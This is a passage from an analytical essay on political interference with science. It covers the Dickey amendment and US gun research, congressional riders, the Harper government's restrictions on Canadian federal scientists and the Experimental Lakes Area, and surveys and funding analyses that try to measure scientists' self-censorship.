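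Critics also had some evidence of advocacy. NRA-ILA quotes Rosenberg as telling the Washington Post in 1994 that people should see guns the way they saw cigarettes, as "dirty, deadly, and banned". The newsletter that Barr complained about had recommended picketing and lobbying, and by Barr's account Satcher agreed that this was improper. Dickey cited medical academics at Harvard and Columbia who thought the firearms research was too biased to count as science. Lowey had expected the charge of bias and had already told the House that the program had passed reviews by the General Accounting Office, the National Academy of Sciences and the health department's inspector general. Even if the research was sound, gun owners had reason to distrust a director who talked like a campaigner.

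Other agencies continued to fund gun research for some years. During the 1996 debate, James Barcia, a Michigan Democrat, noted that Kellermann himself had just received a grant from the Department of Justice. MPR News, citing figures from Mayors Against Illegal Guns, reported that the department's research office funded 32 gun-related studies between 1993 and 1999 but none between 2009 and 2012. Lott accepts that federal funding declined but argues that the number of medical papers about guns never fell. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, however, reports a decade-long decrease in publications.

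These arguments justify the clause better than they justify the cut. A ban on advocacy is a reasonable response to a newsletter that urges its readers to picket. But the committee had already adopted the ban when it cut an amount equal to the gun research budget. That money paid for studies, and the complaints in the House were also about studies. The gap of nearly three years between the article and the clause is weak evidence against retaliation, because Democrats controlled Congress for the first 15 months and the campaign against the center started long before the clause passed. There is no sign that other parts of the CDC received similar treatment. The evidence that the gun findings provoked the cut is strong, stronger than the evidence of retaliation in AHCPR's final budget and much stronger than in the case of the technology office.

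Dickey came to regret his part in it. "It wasn't necessary that all research stop," he told NPR, adding that for some reason it had. According to Lockwood, however, Dickey had called himself a "point man" for the NRA and was at first glad to see the federal research end. If Obey described Dickey's original subcommittee amendment correctly, Dickey had tried to stop the research through legislation, and it stopped even though the final law did not require that.

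Dickey and Rosenberg eventually became friends. In a 2015 Washington Post article, they proposed keeping the clause, to reassure gun owners, and greatly increasing the money for research. Dickey died in 2017. Congress then took roughly that course, clarifying the clause in 2018 and later providing new money.

### How riders work

Congress creates agencies and programs through laws called authorizations, and both chambers have rules against changing existing laws through a spending bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2016), the rules allow riders like the Dickey clause because Congress does not have to fund everything it has authorized. It may therefore prohibit spending on particular activities.

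Whether a rider is allowed can depend on how it is worded. When a member of the House tried to add a sentence to the fiscal 1910 fortifications bill requiring that all materials be American-made, the chair ruled it out of order because it gave an instruction. The House then accepted a version that barred spending on anything except American goods. A proper limitation must be worded as a ban on spending, and it must not give officials new duties or change their discretion under other laws. That may help explain why riders are often vague. A paragraph telling the CDC how to judge whether a study promoted gun control could have counted as a new duty. The rules apply only if a member objects, and the House usually waives most objections before the debate starts. Once a rider is law, it binds the agency whether or not it followed the rules.

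*Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (MacDonald, 2010) argues that riders give majorities in Congress more influence over agencies than political scientists had recognized. A spending bill has a privileged route to the floor, and a president who wants to block one sentence in it has to veto the whole bill, including the money for several departments. A rider can also affect policy without becoming law. *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (MacDonald, 2013) describes a 2001 House vote to stop the Department of Transportation from processing applications from Mexican trucking companies. After the White House threatened a veto, the final law dropped the ban but added safety inspections and $140 million for inspection stations. An agency can also change its behavior because it expects a rider.

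A rider normally lapses with the fiscal year unless Congress enacts it again. This can help a rider last, because members usually start from the previous year's bill, and opponents need a majority each time to remove the rider. Lowey campaigned against the Dickey clause for as long as it existed. In 2015, when she was the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, the committee voted her down 32 to 19, The Trace (2015) reported. Each failed attempt also reminded the CDC that the majority still supported the clause.

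Most riders don't last nearly so long. MacDonald followed 105 riders that blocked regulations between 1989 and 2009, and half of them survived for two years or less. The average was nearly five years because a few lasted for decades, including one on eligibility for the Indian Health Service that was still in force after 21 years. Some disappeared because Congress and the agency had reached a compromise. Riders that began under divided government were 40% to 72% more likely, depending on the model, to lapse once a single party held Congress and the White House. His sample covers regulations, so it may be a poor guide to riders on research. Still, Congress evidently doesn't keep renewing a rider unless somebody wants it. The Dickey clause began under divided government and survived periods of unified control by each party. A determined lobby defended it, while the researchers it harmed had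 no comparable influence over elections.

### Later clauses and what provoked them

In 2011 Congress extended the ban on promoting gun control to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and by Lott's account to every other agency in the health department. The Trace quotes a version of the 1996 clause that covers all the money in that part of the bill, which is broader than the version Obey read to the House and fits the 2011 extension better. A finding probably provoked the extension too. In 2009 Charles Branas and colleagues published an NIH-funded case-control study of shootings in Philadelphia, in which people who had a gun with them were more than four times as likely to be shot in an assault. The study had the same weakness as Kellermann's, since people who expect trouble may be more likely to carry a gun. Its subject and timing suggest a connection to the extension, but they are weaker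 evidence than the 1996 debate, in which members openly attacked the research.

The extension seems to have deterred NIH less than the original clause deterred the CDC. After Obama's directive, NIH funded three studies explicitly about gun injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, while the CDC was still hesitating under much the same restriction. The wording probably mattered less than the CDC's experience of an attempt to abolish one of its centers, which NIH had not faced.

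The Tiahrt Amendment of 2003, named for a Kansas Republican, restricted data instead of research money. It stopped the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from releasing information from its database of gun traces, which show where, when and to whom a dealer first sold a gun that police recovered at a crime scene. According to MPR News, a 1996 analysis of the data found that about 1% of dealers had sold nearly 60% of the guns used in crimes. The result embarrassed the gun trade, although a shop that sells many guns will have more of them turn up at crime scenes even if it does nothing wrong.

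That analysis was seven years old by 2003, so it is unlikely to have prompted the amendment on its own. Lawsuits better explain the timing. Several cities were suing gun makers and dealers, and Chicago's demand for the trace data had reached the Supreme Court. Supporters of the amendment said that releasing the data could expose police investigations. The amendment is better described as an attempt to prevent future findings, since it did not punish the ATF for anything it had concluded. It hindered researchers regardless of who funded them, because they had no other national record of where crime guns came from.

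The 2013 restriction on political science has the weakest connection to any finding. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, persuaded the Senate to bar the National Science Foundation from funding political science unless its director certified that a project would promote national security or American economic interests. Coburn had spent years trying to end these grants and mocked some of the projects, including work on public attitudes to the Senate filibuster, but he objected to spending public money on such questions, whatever the answers.

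In 1996, House Republicans had targeted the same foundation's social science, again objecting to the field rather than to a particular result. The Consortium of Social Science Associations reported that the science committee, under Robert Walker, had told the foundation to cut the number of its directorates and suggested the social science one as a candidate, calling some of its research a low priority when money was tight. Democrats on the committee objected that no hearing had produced evidence for this view.

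Coburn's clause also shows how loosely Congress applies its own rules, because a requirement to certify projects looks very much like a new duty. The foundation cancelled a round of political science grants in the summer of 2013. No lobby comparable to the NRA backed the clause, and Congress left it out of the spending law it passed in January 2014.

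## 2006 to 2015: Canadian federal scientists and the Experimental Lakes Area

The fights over AHCPR and gun research were in Congress, where one chamber or committee could undo part of what another had done. Canadian research bodies have less of this protection, because a prime minister whose party holds a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass a budget much as the cabinet wrote it. Stephen Harper, a Conservative, was prime minister from 2006 to 2015 and had a majority from 2011. His government restricted what federal scientists could say to reporters, ended the compulsory long-form census and, in 2012, decided to close the Experimental Lakes Area, a freshwater research site in Ontario. Critics said the government wanted to keep science from hindering oil and other resource projects. Some of the cases in which scientists were kept from speaking to reporters support this charge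 fairly well, but the evidence about the lakes is much weaker.

### Permission to speak to reporters

Environment Canada, the federal environment department, adopted its first formal media policy in late 2007. The managers who drew it up wanted "one department, one voice" and complained that interviews sometimes took ministers by surprise. Scientists now had to refer reporters' calls to the media relations office. According to The Tyee's *Feds Fire Back at Tyee's 'Muzzled Scientists' Column* (2010), the office could then ask the scientist to reply "with approved lines", reply itself, or pass the call to the minister's office. By 2012 the department needed approval from the minister's office to answer anything except routine weather questions. It also sent some requests, including questions about climate policy and calls from major news outlets, to the Privy Council Office, which supports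 the prime minister.

So many people were involved in approving interviews that a request could fail without anyone refusing it. On the morning of May 8, 2014, The Canadian Press, a news agency, asked to speak to Max Bothwell, a federal scientist in British Columbia who had just co-written an article on the origins of didymo, a river alga nicknamed "rock snot". Global News' *Trying to get Environment Canada to talk about rock snot no easy task* describes what happened next, using 110 pages of internal emails involving 16 communications staff. To speed things up, Bothwell offered to look for the answers that officials had approved for his previous interview. Nobody seems to have found them, so approval had to start again. The acting manager of media relations asked colleagues to draft answers and said he would schedule the interview once he had the necessary approvals. Many hours after the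 request, a communications adviser sent draft answers to the director general for water science and said media relations was negotiating with the agency "to buy us more time". The agency published its story without interviewing Bothwell.

A slow procedure is enough to explain why the interview never happened. Some of the caution may have come from a page of the file that attributed the algal blooms to "global climate change factors", but nobody objected to that statement in the emails in the news report.

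Another request gives better evidence of motive. In October 2013 Sam Fenn, who produced a campus radio show, asked to interview David Tarasick, an ozone researcher at Environment Canada. Fenn recounts in The Terry Project's *Newly Released Emails Show how the Harper Government Silences Scientists* that a press officer strongly recommended the interview and another official approved it a couple of hours later. After Fenn mentioned that he was also interested in the muzzling of scientists, the department offered only written answers. Fenn is hardly neutral, but he had the department's emails, and his new topic was the only obvious change between the approval and the withdrawal. Tarasick's findings were not the problem this time, but in 2011 the department had kept him from speaking to reporters for two weeks after he co-wrote a paper on a record loss of Arctic ozone.

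Other departments had similar rules. From March 2010, Natural Resources Canada required the minister's office to approve certain interviews in advance. *Media rules muzzle federal scientists*, published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, reports that this stopped Scott Dallimore from answering reporters' questions about a flood 13,000 years ago. Dallimore told the press office that his paper had no connection with energy or man-made climate change, but permission came after the reporters' deadlines. Research on an ice-age flood was very unlikely to embarrass the government, so the delay looks more like the result of a general wish for control and nervous staff than an attempt to hide a finding.

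The oil sands, Alberta's deposits of heavy oil, were a more sensitive subject. In November 2011 Environment Canada scientists told a conference in Boston that contaminants were accumulating in snow near oil sands operations, confirming a University of Alberta study. De Souza (2012) reported that officials had discouraged the scientists from speaking to journalists about it and had given them a script for 20 expected questions. Fisheries and Oceans Canada later refused to let a scientist discuss the environmental effects of the oil sands with Postmedia News because the department objected to a recent Postmedia article, according to SEJ's *Canadian Agency Bars Interview With Postmedia Because of Expose*. The article had quoted an internal memo warning that some oil sands projects could harm fish habitat. The refusal came soon after this specific finding became public, and a government spokesman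 gave the reason in writing. However, the department was punishing the news company, and there is no sign that it cut the scientists' funding.

In 2011 the Privy Council Office kept Kristi Miller, a salmon geneticist at Fisheries and Oceans, from giving interviews for months after she published research on the decline of sockeye salmon in the Fraser River. It cited a judicial inquiry into the same decline, at which she later testified. This case is harder to judge because governments often avoid public comment during an inquiry. But her study was already in print and her co-authors were free to discuss it, so her silence did little to protect the inquiry.

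### The fall in climate coverage

The best-known figure for the rules' effect comes from an internal Environment Canada analysis, which found that media coverage of climate science had fallen by over 80%. An employee leaked the document, and an environmental coalition made it public. According to Global News' *Climate-change scientists feel 'muzzled' by Ottawa*, four prominent scientists in the analysis appeared in 99 newspaper clippings in the first nine months of 2007 but only 12 in the same months of 2008, a fall of 88%.

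The comparison covers only four people. Climate news was also unusually heavy in 2007 because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a major assessment, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the new policy. But the same analysis found that requests had dropped, particularly from large news organizations with same-day deadlines. Journalists on short deadlines would be the first to give up on a slow approval process.

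Environment Canada replied that it had answered 254 climate-related requests in 2008 and 428 in 2009, and that its scientists published about 700 peer-reviewed articles a year. The articles are a fair point, since the rules did not stop scientists from publishing in journals. But the request figures include responses of any kind, so a written reply from a press officer counts as much as an interview. According to a later letter from the department's two most senior officials, reported by The Narwhal, the department received 316 requests for interviews with scientists in 2013 and approved 246, refusing 22%. That rate understates the effect of the rules, because an approval still counts if it arrives after the reporter's deadline, and reporters who had stopped asking are not included.

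### The Information Commissioner's findings

In 2013 Suzanne Legault, Canada's Information Commissioner, began investigating whether these practices interfered with the public's legal right to information. The campaign group Democracy Watch and the University of Victoria's environmental law clinic had complained to her. *Canada to probe alleged 'muzzling' of scientists* (2013) reported that a study from the university had described restrictions on research into prehistoric floods, Arctic ozone and snow.

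Legault finished her investigation in February 2018. According to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2017-2018 Annexes*, she found nothing wrong with the written policies but concluded that departments had not applied them in line with their stated aim of meeting the public's need for information. Her staff also observed fear among the public servants they interviewed, consistent with a union survey described in PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* (2015). National Observer's *Harper government broke its own rules by muzzling scientists, investigation finds* (2018) reported that she upheld the complaint against six of seven government bodies and cleared the Department of National Defence. The Harper government had appointed Legault, so her conclusions would be hard to dismiss as partisan.

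However, her investigation covered 2002 to 2014, including four years before Harper took office, and the published summary does not separate the two periods. She also examined how departments handled information but not why. Jake Enwright, a former spokesman for Harper's industry minister, claimed he "literally had to fight" public servants when he wanted a scientist to speak to the media. If he was right, some of the obstruction came from cautious officials rather than ministers. But officials had reason to be cautious when a minister's office could overrule them on individual interviews.

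### The end of the compulsory long-form census

In June 2010 the government quietly announced that it would drop the compulsory long census form, which Canada had used for 35 years, and replace it with a voluntary survey. The three opposition parties objected, according to Pew Research Center's *Canada's Chief Statistician Quits Over Census Changes*. Together they held most of the seats in the House of Commons, but the cabinet could set the census questions without a vote.

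Munir Sheikh, the head of Statistics Canada, resigned on July 21. He wrote that a voluntary survey "can not" replace a mandatory census. Maclean's' *The chief statistician steps aside* notes that Harper had appointed him in 2008. Global News' *StatsCan boss quits over census changes* reported that Sheikh said the law prevented him from revealing his advice.

Sheikh objected that the people who answer a voluntary survey differ from those who don't. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 households are poor, and that half of the poor households reply, compared with 80% of the others. The survey receives 100 replies from poor households and 640 from the rest, so the estimated poverty rate is 13.5% when the true rate is 20%. Sending the form to more households would reduce random error but not this bias. Statisticians can correct for the bias if they have a reliable count of poor households from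 another source, but the long form was one of the main sources they would have used.

Tony Clement, the industry minister, argued in a Government of Canada (2010) statement that people should not be threatened with fines or jail for refusing to disclose private details, such as how many bedrooms they had. This is a reasonable objection to compulsion. CTV News' *Head of StatsCan resigns over census changes* reports that the government planned to spend more on the voluntary survey, so saving money was not the reason. There is also no evidence that a particular statistic had angered ministers. Like the Tiahrt Amendment on gun traces, the decision mainly limited future findings. Sheikh resigned and was not dismissed, although his departure left the agency without a chief willing to defend the old method.

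### Experiments on whole lakes

The Experimental Lakes Area consists of 58 lakes and a laboratory complex in a remote part of northwestern Ontario, where fieldwork began in 1968. The idea came partly from earlier experiments on two lakes in the American Midwest, according to the Center for Limnology's *Canada Closing World-Renowned Experimental Lakes Area* (2012). In a whole-lake experiment, scientists study a lake in its normal state, change one thing, and compare the results with their earlier measurements and with nearby undisturbed lakes. A laboratory tank can show whether a pollutant kills a fish, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the fish will starve because the pollutant has killed its prey.

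The most famous experiment tested what causes algal blooms. In 1973 researchers divided a lake in two with a curtain and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. The half with phosphorus turned green with algae, while the other stayed fairly clear. *Canada funding cuts drop lake research program* (Rabalais, 2012) credits the site with helping to bring about phosphate controls in the Great Lakes basin.

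To study acid rain, researchers added acid to another lake over eight years, lowering its pH from 6.8 to 5.0. By the time the pH reached 5.8, some of the animals that lake trout ate had disappeared. Adult trout were still alive then, so a survey of large fish would have missed the early damage. The trout later stopped reproducing. The results influenced the 1991 air quality agreement between Canada and the United States.

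When researchers flooded a wetland to imitate a hydroelectric reservoir, it produced more greenhouse gases and more methylmercury, the toxic form of mercury that builds up in fish. Other experiments showed that the synthetic hormone in birth-control pills could cause a fish population to collapse. By 2012, research at the site also covered climate change and nano-silver particles, according to the University of Waterloo (2012).

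### The decision to close the site

The Experimental Lakes Area cost about C$2 million a year to run, according to McDiarmid (2012) in *Lakes research facility's closure 'a disgrace,' NDP says*. Fisheries and Oceans Canada, which ran the site, told staff on May 17, 2012, that it would close the following March. Managers told them that the government would make no official announcement, according to a news report reproduced in Progressive Rambler's *Groundbreaking research station to shut* (2012). Later that day the department confirmed the decision in a statement, saying it would no longer do research that required manipulating whole lakes and would try to transfer the site to universities or provinces.

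The government defended the closure as a way to save money and move toward more applied work. Robert Chisholm, fisheries critic for the opposition New Democrats, rejected the cost-saving argument in the party's *Experimental Lakes Area* (2012) and called the closure another attempt to muzzle environmental scientists. Six months after the decision, the Coalition to Save ELA complained in *Minister Shea tries, unsuccessfully, to defend cancellation of Experimental Lakes Area* (2012) that the department had still not explained it adequately.

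The second reason is hard to accept as stated, because research that led to phosphate controls was clearly applied. The department may have meant only that acid rain and reservoirs were no longer its responsibility. Saving $2 million made little difference to a national government, but a remote station with its own staff is an easy cut for a department ordered to reduce spending. Scientists also said that the department had tried to get rid of the site before, under both Liberal and Conservative governments. If so, some officials already wanted to get rid of it, regardless of what Harper's ministers thought of environmental research.

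No single finding seems to have provoked the closure. The phosphorus work was almost 40 years old and the acid rain agreement was 21. The site's results had probably annoyed detergent makers, power companies and dam builders over the years, but it had stayed open. Critics could reasonably reply that ministers were more worried about future research than old results, especially with oil sands production growing. That would still be funding retaliation, but showing it would require evidence that a planned study worried someone in government, and the critics quoted above did not name one.

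There is stronger evidence of a broader hostility to environmental research. The 2012 budget and the bill that implemented it also weakened the Fisheries Act and the law on environmental assessment, which regulated resource projects. The government cut funding for the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, an advisory agency, and John Baird, the foreign minister, linked that cut to the agency's support for a carbon tax. His remark is much stronger evidence of retaliation than anything ministers are known to have said about the lakes, because it shows that at least one senior minister thought unwelcome advice was a good reason to stop funding an agency. But the research station was in another minister's department, and the remark does not show that the same reasoning applied there. The decision about the lakes therefore fits a change of priorities better than punishment for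 a result.

The search for a new operator also suggests that ministers were not determined to end the research. According to a Government of Canada (2013) statement, talks with possible operators began in May 2012, the month of the decision, and the government later announced a transfer to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (Government of Canada, 2014). In 2012, however, a transfer to universities looked unlikely. A month before the department told its staff about the closure, the federal research council had stopped taking applications to a program that helped pay the running costs of major research facilities.

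## 2003 to 2026: Measuring self-censorship among scientists

Environment Canada could count the interviews it refused, but not the ones reporters had stopped requesting. Self-censorship among scientists is even harder to measure, because most of the evidence is work that was never done. A cancelled study leaves a budget line and emails objecting to the decision, but a study that a scientist decides not to propose may leave no record. The scientist may also have dropped it for reasons other than fear of retaliation.

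Some researchers have asked scientists what they avoided. The answers can include motives, but the results depend on who responds and how well they remember. Other researchers have compared the number of publications and grants with the number they would have expected. This method doesn't rely on memory, but it doesn't show motives, and the expected number can only be estimated.

### The 2003 list of grants

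In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed withdrawing National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding from five research grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. In October, Republican members asked the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, to justify those five grants and five others. The next day a committee aide who was supposed to send Zerhouni's office the list of ten mistakenly sent a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, later claimed to have written the longer list. The Republicans apologized and asked NIH to ignore it. Zerhouni reviewed every grant on it anyway, found them all scientifically sound, and withdrew no money.

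Nobody lost a grant, so any change in the researchers' behavior must have had another cause. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of them two to three years later. She chose them at random within groups based on seniority, employer and how publicly Congress had singled them out. She used the interviews to write a questionnaire and sent it to all 162 researchers involved in the controversy, of whom 82 (51%) completed it.

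Half of the researchers had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. Most regarded this as cosmetic, and some said that NIH's own staff had recommended it. But 24% had gone further: 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and 7% had redesigned their work to make it less sensitive. (The article's abstract slightly overstates this as a quarter eliminating entire topics.) One researcher replaced a study of single people with minority sexual preferences with one of married heterosexual couples. Four people changed careers, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

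Although 71% agreed that the controversy had a chilling effect, only about a third thought it had reduced their own chances of getting NIH money, and all but eight had applied to NIH again. Kempner's explanation is that they censored themselves and believed this would protect them. One in ten said they had felt proud to be on the list, but even the defiant censored themselves.

Scientists always adapt their proposals to what funders want, so Kempner counted a change only if the researcher attributed it to the controversy. The rule is sensible, but people can misremember their reasons after three years, and someone whose next application failed might prefer to blame Congress. She also had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list, and she accepts that her study cannot establish cause.

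A comparison group matters because scientists also censor themselves for reasons unrelated to government. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors were more reluctant to share their views on every controversial conclusion the researchers asked about. Fear of colleagues explains that pattern better than fear of Congress does. According to *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, between 4% and 11% of faculty in a national survey had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research.

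### Surveys of government scientists

Unlike university researchers, who can look for another funder, government scientists work for the people who might punish them. In June 2013 the Canadian federal scientists' union had the polling firm Environics survey its members about the Harper government's media rules. Research Money's *Majority of federal scientists say they are not allowed to speak freely* reported that 4,069 of the 15,398 members invited (26%) replied. The union published the results as *The Big Chill*. The Narwhal reported that 90% said they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 37% said that someone had directly stopped them in the previous five years. 86% expected a reprimand if they told the media about a departmental decision that their own research showed to be against the public interest.

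The first two figures mainly measure direct control. The third comes closer to measuring a chilling effect, but it records what scientists expected, not how many kept quiet as a result. As with Canada's voluntary census survey, the people who replied may have differed from those who did not, and the union's margin of error of 1.6 percentage points does not account for that. If none of the three-quarters who did not reply had ever been stopped from speaking, the 37% of respondents who had been would make up 10% of everyone invited. The true share is probably higher, because it is unlikely that every member with such an experience replied. Even 10% would be about 1,500 scientists, so the result is hard to attribute to a few disgruntled employees.

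The largest American surveys come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that surveyed federal scientists nine times between 2005 and 2018. In February and March 2018 it invited more than 63,000 people in 16 agencies, and Iowa State University collected the answers by web, paper form and telephone (Larson and Connor, 2018, *A Survey of Federal Scientists*). Just over 4,200 people replied, and hundreds of them reported censoring themselves (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2018). The response rate was about 7%, which Carter (2018) acknowledged in *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists* was lower than usual. The survey therefore shows that self-censorship occurred in federal agencies but gives little indication of how common it was. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) later analyzed the same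 data in a peer-reviewed journal and has the same limitation.

Repeating a survey can help, because comparing the results largely cancels out any bias that stays the same. About half of the respondents in 2018 said that political interests hindered science-based decisions. By 2022, under President Biden, the share had fallen to a little over a third, according to Government Executive (2023). But the later survey covered only six agencies (Desikan and Carter, 2023, *Getting Science Back on Track*). People who answer this group's surveys may also be unusually hostile to Trump, in which case their answers would have improved under Biden whatever the agencies did.

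The differences between agencies in 2018 are somewhat better evidence. Respondents at the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency reported more interference and censorship than those elsewhere, although all of them worked for the same president. If dislike of Trump fully explained the answers, they should have differed less between agencies. But response rates differed too, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2018) advises readers to take this into account.

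Both organizations had an interest in the results. The Canadian union was in a dispute with the government over the media rules, and the American group campaigns against political interference in science. Hiring outside firms to collect the answers makes fabrication unlikely, but it does not prevent slanted questions or selective headlines, and people who already agree with the sponsor may be more likely to reply. Some of the American group's other figures are weaker than its surveys. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) counted far more "attacks on science" in the first six months of Trump's second term than in the whole of his first, but it had changed its counting method in between, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real.

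### Fear of reprisal in 2025 and 2026

The best recent figures on fear inside the US government cover all federal employees, not just scientists. In August 2025 the Office of Personnel Management cancelled that year's survey of federal staff. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit, ran its own survey instead and received about 11,000 replies, according to Washington Technology's *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores 'layer cake of trauma'* (2026). The Partnership reported that only 22.5% of respondents were confident they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution. The official figure for 2024 was 71.9%, according to INR Forum's *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026).

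These were different surveys, so some of the fall may come from who chose to answer. If confidence had not changed, 719 of every 1,000 employees would still feel safe and 281 would not. To get a result of 22.5%, the survey would then need replies from, say, 5% of the first group and 44% of the second (36 confident people among 160 replies). Employees who felt unsafe would have had to be about nine times as likely to reply. An outside group's survey might well attract unhappy people, but a ninefold difference seems extreme, so confidence very probably fell a good deal. Still, the question was about reporting lawbreaking, and employees who are afraid to do that may still do the same research as before.

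The recent surveys that ask about research itself mostly cover universities. Welch and Johnson, in *Self-censorship, more stress, tougher recruiting*, surveyed 280 academic scientists from 131 universities in 2026. They drew their sample at random, which is better than an open invitation, although people can still decline. With 280 replies, random error alone is about six percentage points either way. According to Techdirt's version of the article, *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, about half reported less motivation at work and over two-thirds reported more stress, but most had not changed their efforts to win federal money. The researchers on the 2003 list had also kept applying, so a steady number of applications is poor evidence that scientists are not censoring themselves.

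Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield also conducted a national survey. In *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), they conclude that faculty members' self-censorship in teaching is now "spilling over into their research agendas" (quoted in Stephen's Lighthouse, 2026).

Self-selection can understate fear as well as exaggerate it. The Wildlife Society, writing about a 2025 survey by 14 scientific societies, noted that the researchers worst affected by federal policy may have been the most likely to reply, while government employees and immigrants may have stayed away for fear of retaliation. Government employees had particular reason to be careful that year. In the summer, at least two agencies put staff on leave after they spoke out, and some later lost their jobs, according to Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts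 of Federal Cuts*. In Kempner's earlier research, three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic. A low response rate therefore makes a survey's figures less certain but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

### Predicting gun research from death rates

*Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (Stark and Shah, 2017) gives the largest estimate of missing gun research. Stark and Shah took death rates for 2004 to 2014 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), excluded 13 vague categories and kept the 30 leading causes of death. They matched each cause to the subject headings that librarians use to index medical articles. They used these headings to count articles in MEDLINE, a database of medical journals, and to add up federal grants in another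 database, both for 2004 to 2015.

They then fitted two lines through the 30 causes, one predicting funding from the death rate and the other predicting articles. The funding line had the form

log(funding) = a + b × log(death rate),

where *a* and *b* are the values that fit the 30 causes best. Logarithms keep heart disease and cancer from swamping everything else. If, hypothetically, *b* were 1 and the line predicted $1 billion for a cause that killed ten people in every 100,000, it would predict $500 million for one that killed five. If the second cause actually received $10 million, it would have 2% of the predicted amount.

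Gun violence received $22 million in funding, 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. The second line predicted 38,897 articles, but the database held 1,738, or 4.5% of that number. Relative to its death rate, gun violence had the fewest articles of the 30 causes of death and the least funding of any except falls.

The result for falls suggests that the Dickey Amendment, the 1996 clause against promoting gun control, does not explain the whole shortfall. Congress had not restricted research into falls, yet falls received even less funding relative to their death rate. Stark and Shah acknowledge that injury research generally gets little support, citing an article from 1986, ten years before the clause. But gun violence also had less money and fewer articles than car crashes and poisoning, so a general neglect of injuries does not fully explain the shortfall either.

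Lott, the economist who opposes gun control, objects that a death rate does not show how much research a problem needs. A drug trial may cost far more than an analysis of crime records, and the two may not save the same number of lives per dollar. He also notes that medical databases miss much of the work of economists and criminologists. Both objections are sound. Researchers can reasonably use death rates to argue that a subject deserves more money, but the rates are a poor guide to how much it would have received without political interference.

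The Trace (2017) reported that critics were angry that the same article compared gun violence with sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. Stark and Shah wrote that the two killed about as many people, but gun research received only 0.7% as much funding as sepsis research. If the CDC's mortality file undercounts sepsis deaths, that comparison makes sepsis research look overfunded.

Congress took $2.6 million from the CDC's injury center in 1996. If the CDC had spent that amount on gun research every year from 2004 to 2015, the total would have been about $31 million. That would have more than doubled the $22 million that gun research actually received, but it is only about 2% of the gap between $22 million and $1.4 billion. Even if fear had kept away ten times as much money as the cut, the two together would explain only about a quarter of the gap. By this rough estimate, the cut could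 have badly damaged gun research and still be a minor cause of the shortfall that Stark and Shah calculated.

The figures for 2004 to 2015 are not enough to attribute the shortfall to the clause, because the same calculation was not done for the years before 1996. If gun research was already receiving only 2% of its predicted funding then, the clause changed little, whereas a figure of 50% would mean that its share fell sharply in between.

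### Research before and after the clause

Ted Alcorn, who worked for the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety, did look at earlier years, and identified over 2,000 articles on gun violence published between 1960 and 2014. In an interview, *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (2016), he said that the field had grown rapidly until the mid-1990s, and that its share of all scientific research then fell by 64% over 15 years before starting to recover in 2013. His employer's press release, *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (Everytown for Gun Safety, 2016), stated that "articles about gun violence decreased 64 percent", which describes a fall in the number of articles rather than in their share of research.

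According to Lott, an opponent of gun control, the number of medical articles about guns was roughly flat between 1996 and 2012, while the total number of medical articles rose by 133%. That growth alone would reduce the share of articles about guns by 57%. Lott's data come from medical journals and Alcorn's from a wider range of research, so the two are not exactly comparable, but growth in other research could account for most of the 64% fall in share that Alcorn found. Alcorn, a researcher for a gun-control group, roughly agrees with Lott about the number of articles, describing the field as "stagnating" between 1998 and 2012.

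Researchers disagree about what would have happened otherwise. If gun research had kept pace with the rest of medicine, more than twice as many articles would have been published in 2012. That assumption is plausible, because the field had been growing fast before 1996. But gun homicides fell during the late 1990s, so interest might have leveled off anyway.

A better test would compare the trend in gun research with the trend in research on other injuries, before and after 1996. If both had been growing at the same rate until then and only gun research stalled, the case against Congress would be much stronger. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of fear from the effect of losing money, for example by looking at scientists who had never depended on the CDC. If those scientists had abandoned the subject too, lost grants could not be their reason.

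Lott argues that the loss of federal money cannot have mattered much, because only 3.2% of the medical articles on guns from 1992 to 2013 mentioned federal funding. But only about 15% mentioned any outside funding, so some authors may not have disclosed theirs. Federal money may also have paid for data that other researchers used without receiving a grant.

The often-repeated claim that gun research fell by 90% is about the CDC's own spending. Rosenberg, the former director of the CDC's injury center, writes in *Let's Bring the Full Power of Science to Gun Violence Prevention* that CDC-funded gun research fell by more than 90% after 1999. Everytown for Gun Safety's *CDC funding for gun injury prevention fell by 92 percent* uses the agency's budget data, which show a fall from $3,211,557 in 1996 to $269,398 in 2019. The 92% is calculated correctly, and adjusting for inflation would make the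 fall somewhat larger. Mother Jones cites another Everytown figure, a fall of 96% by 2012, which would mean that spending had recovered slightly by 2019.

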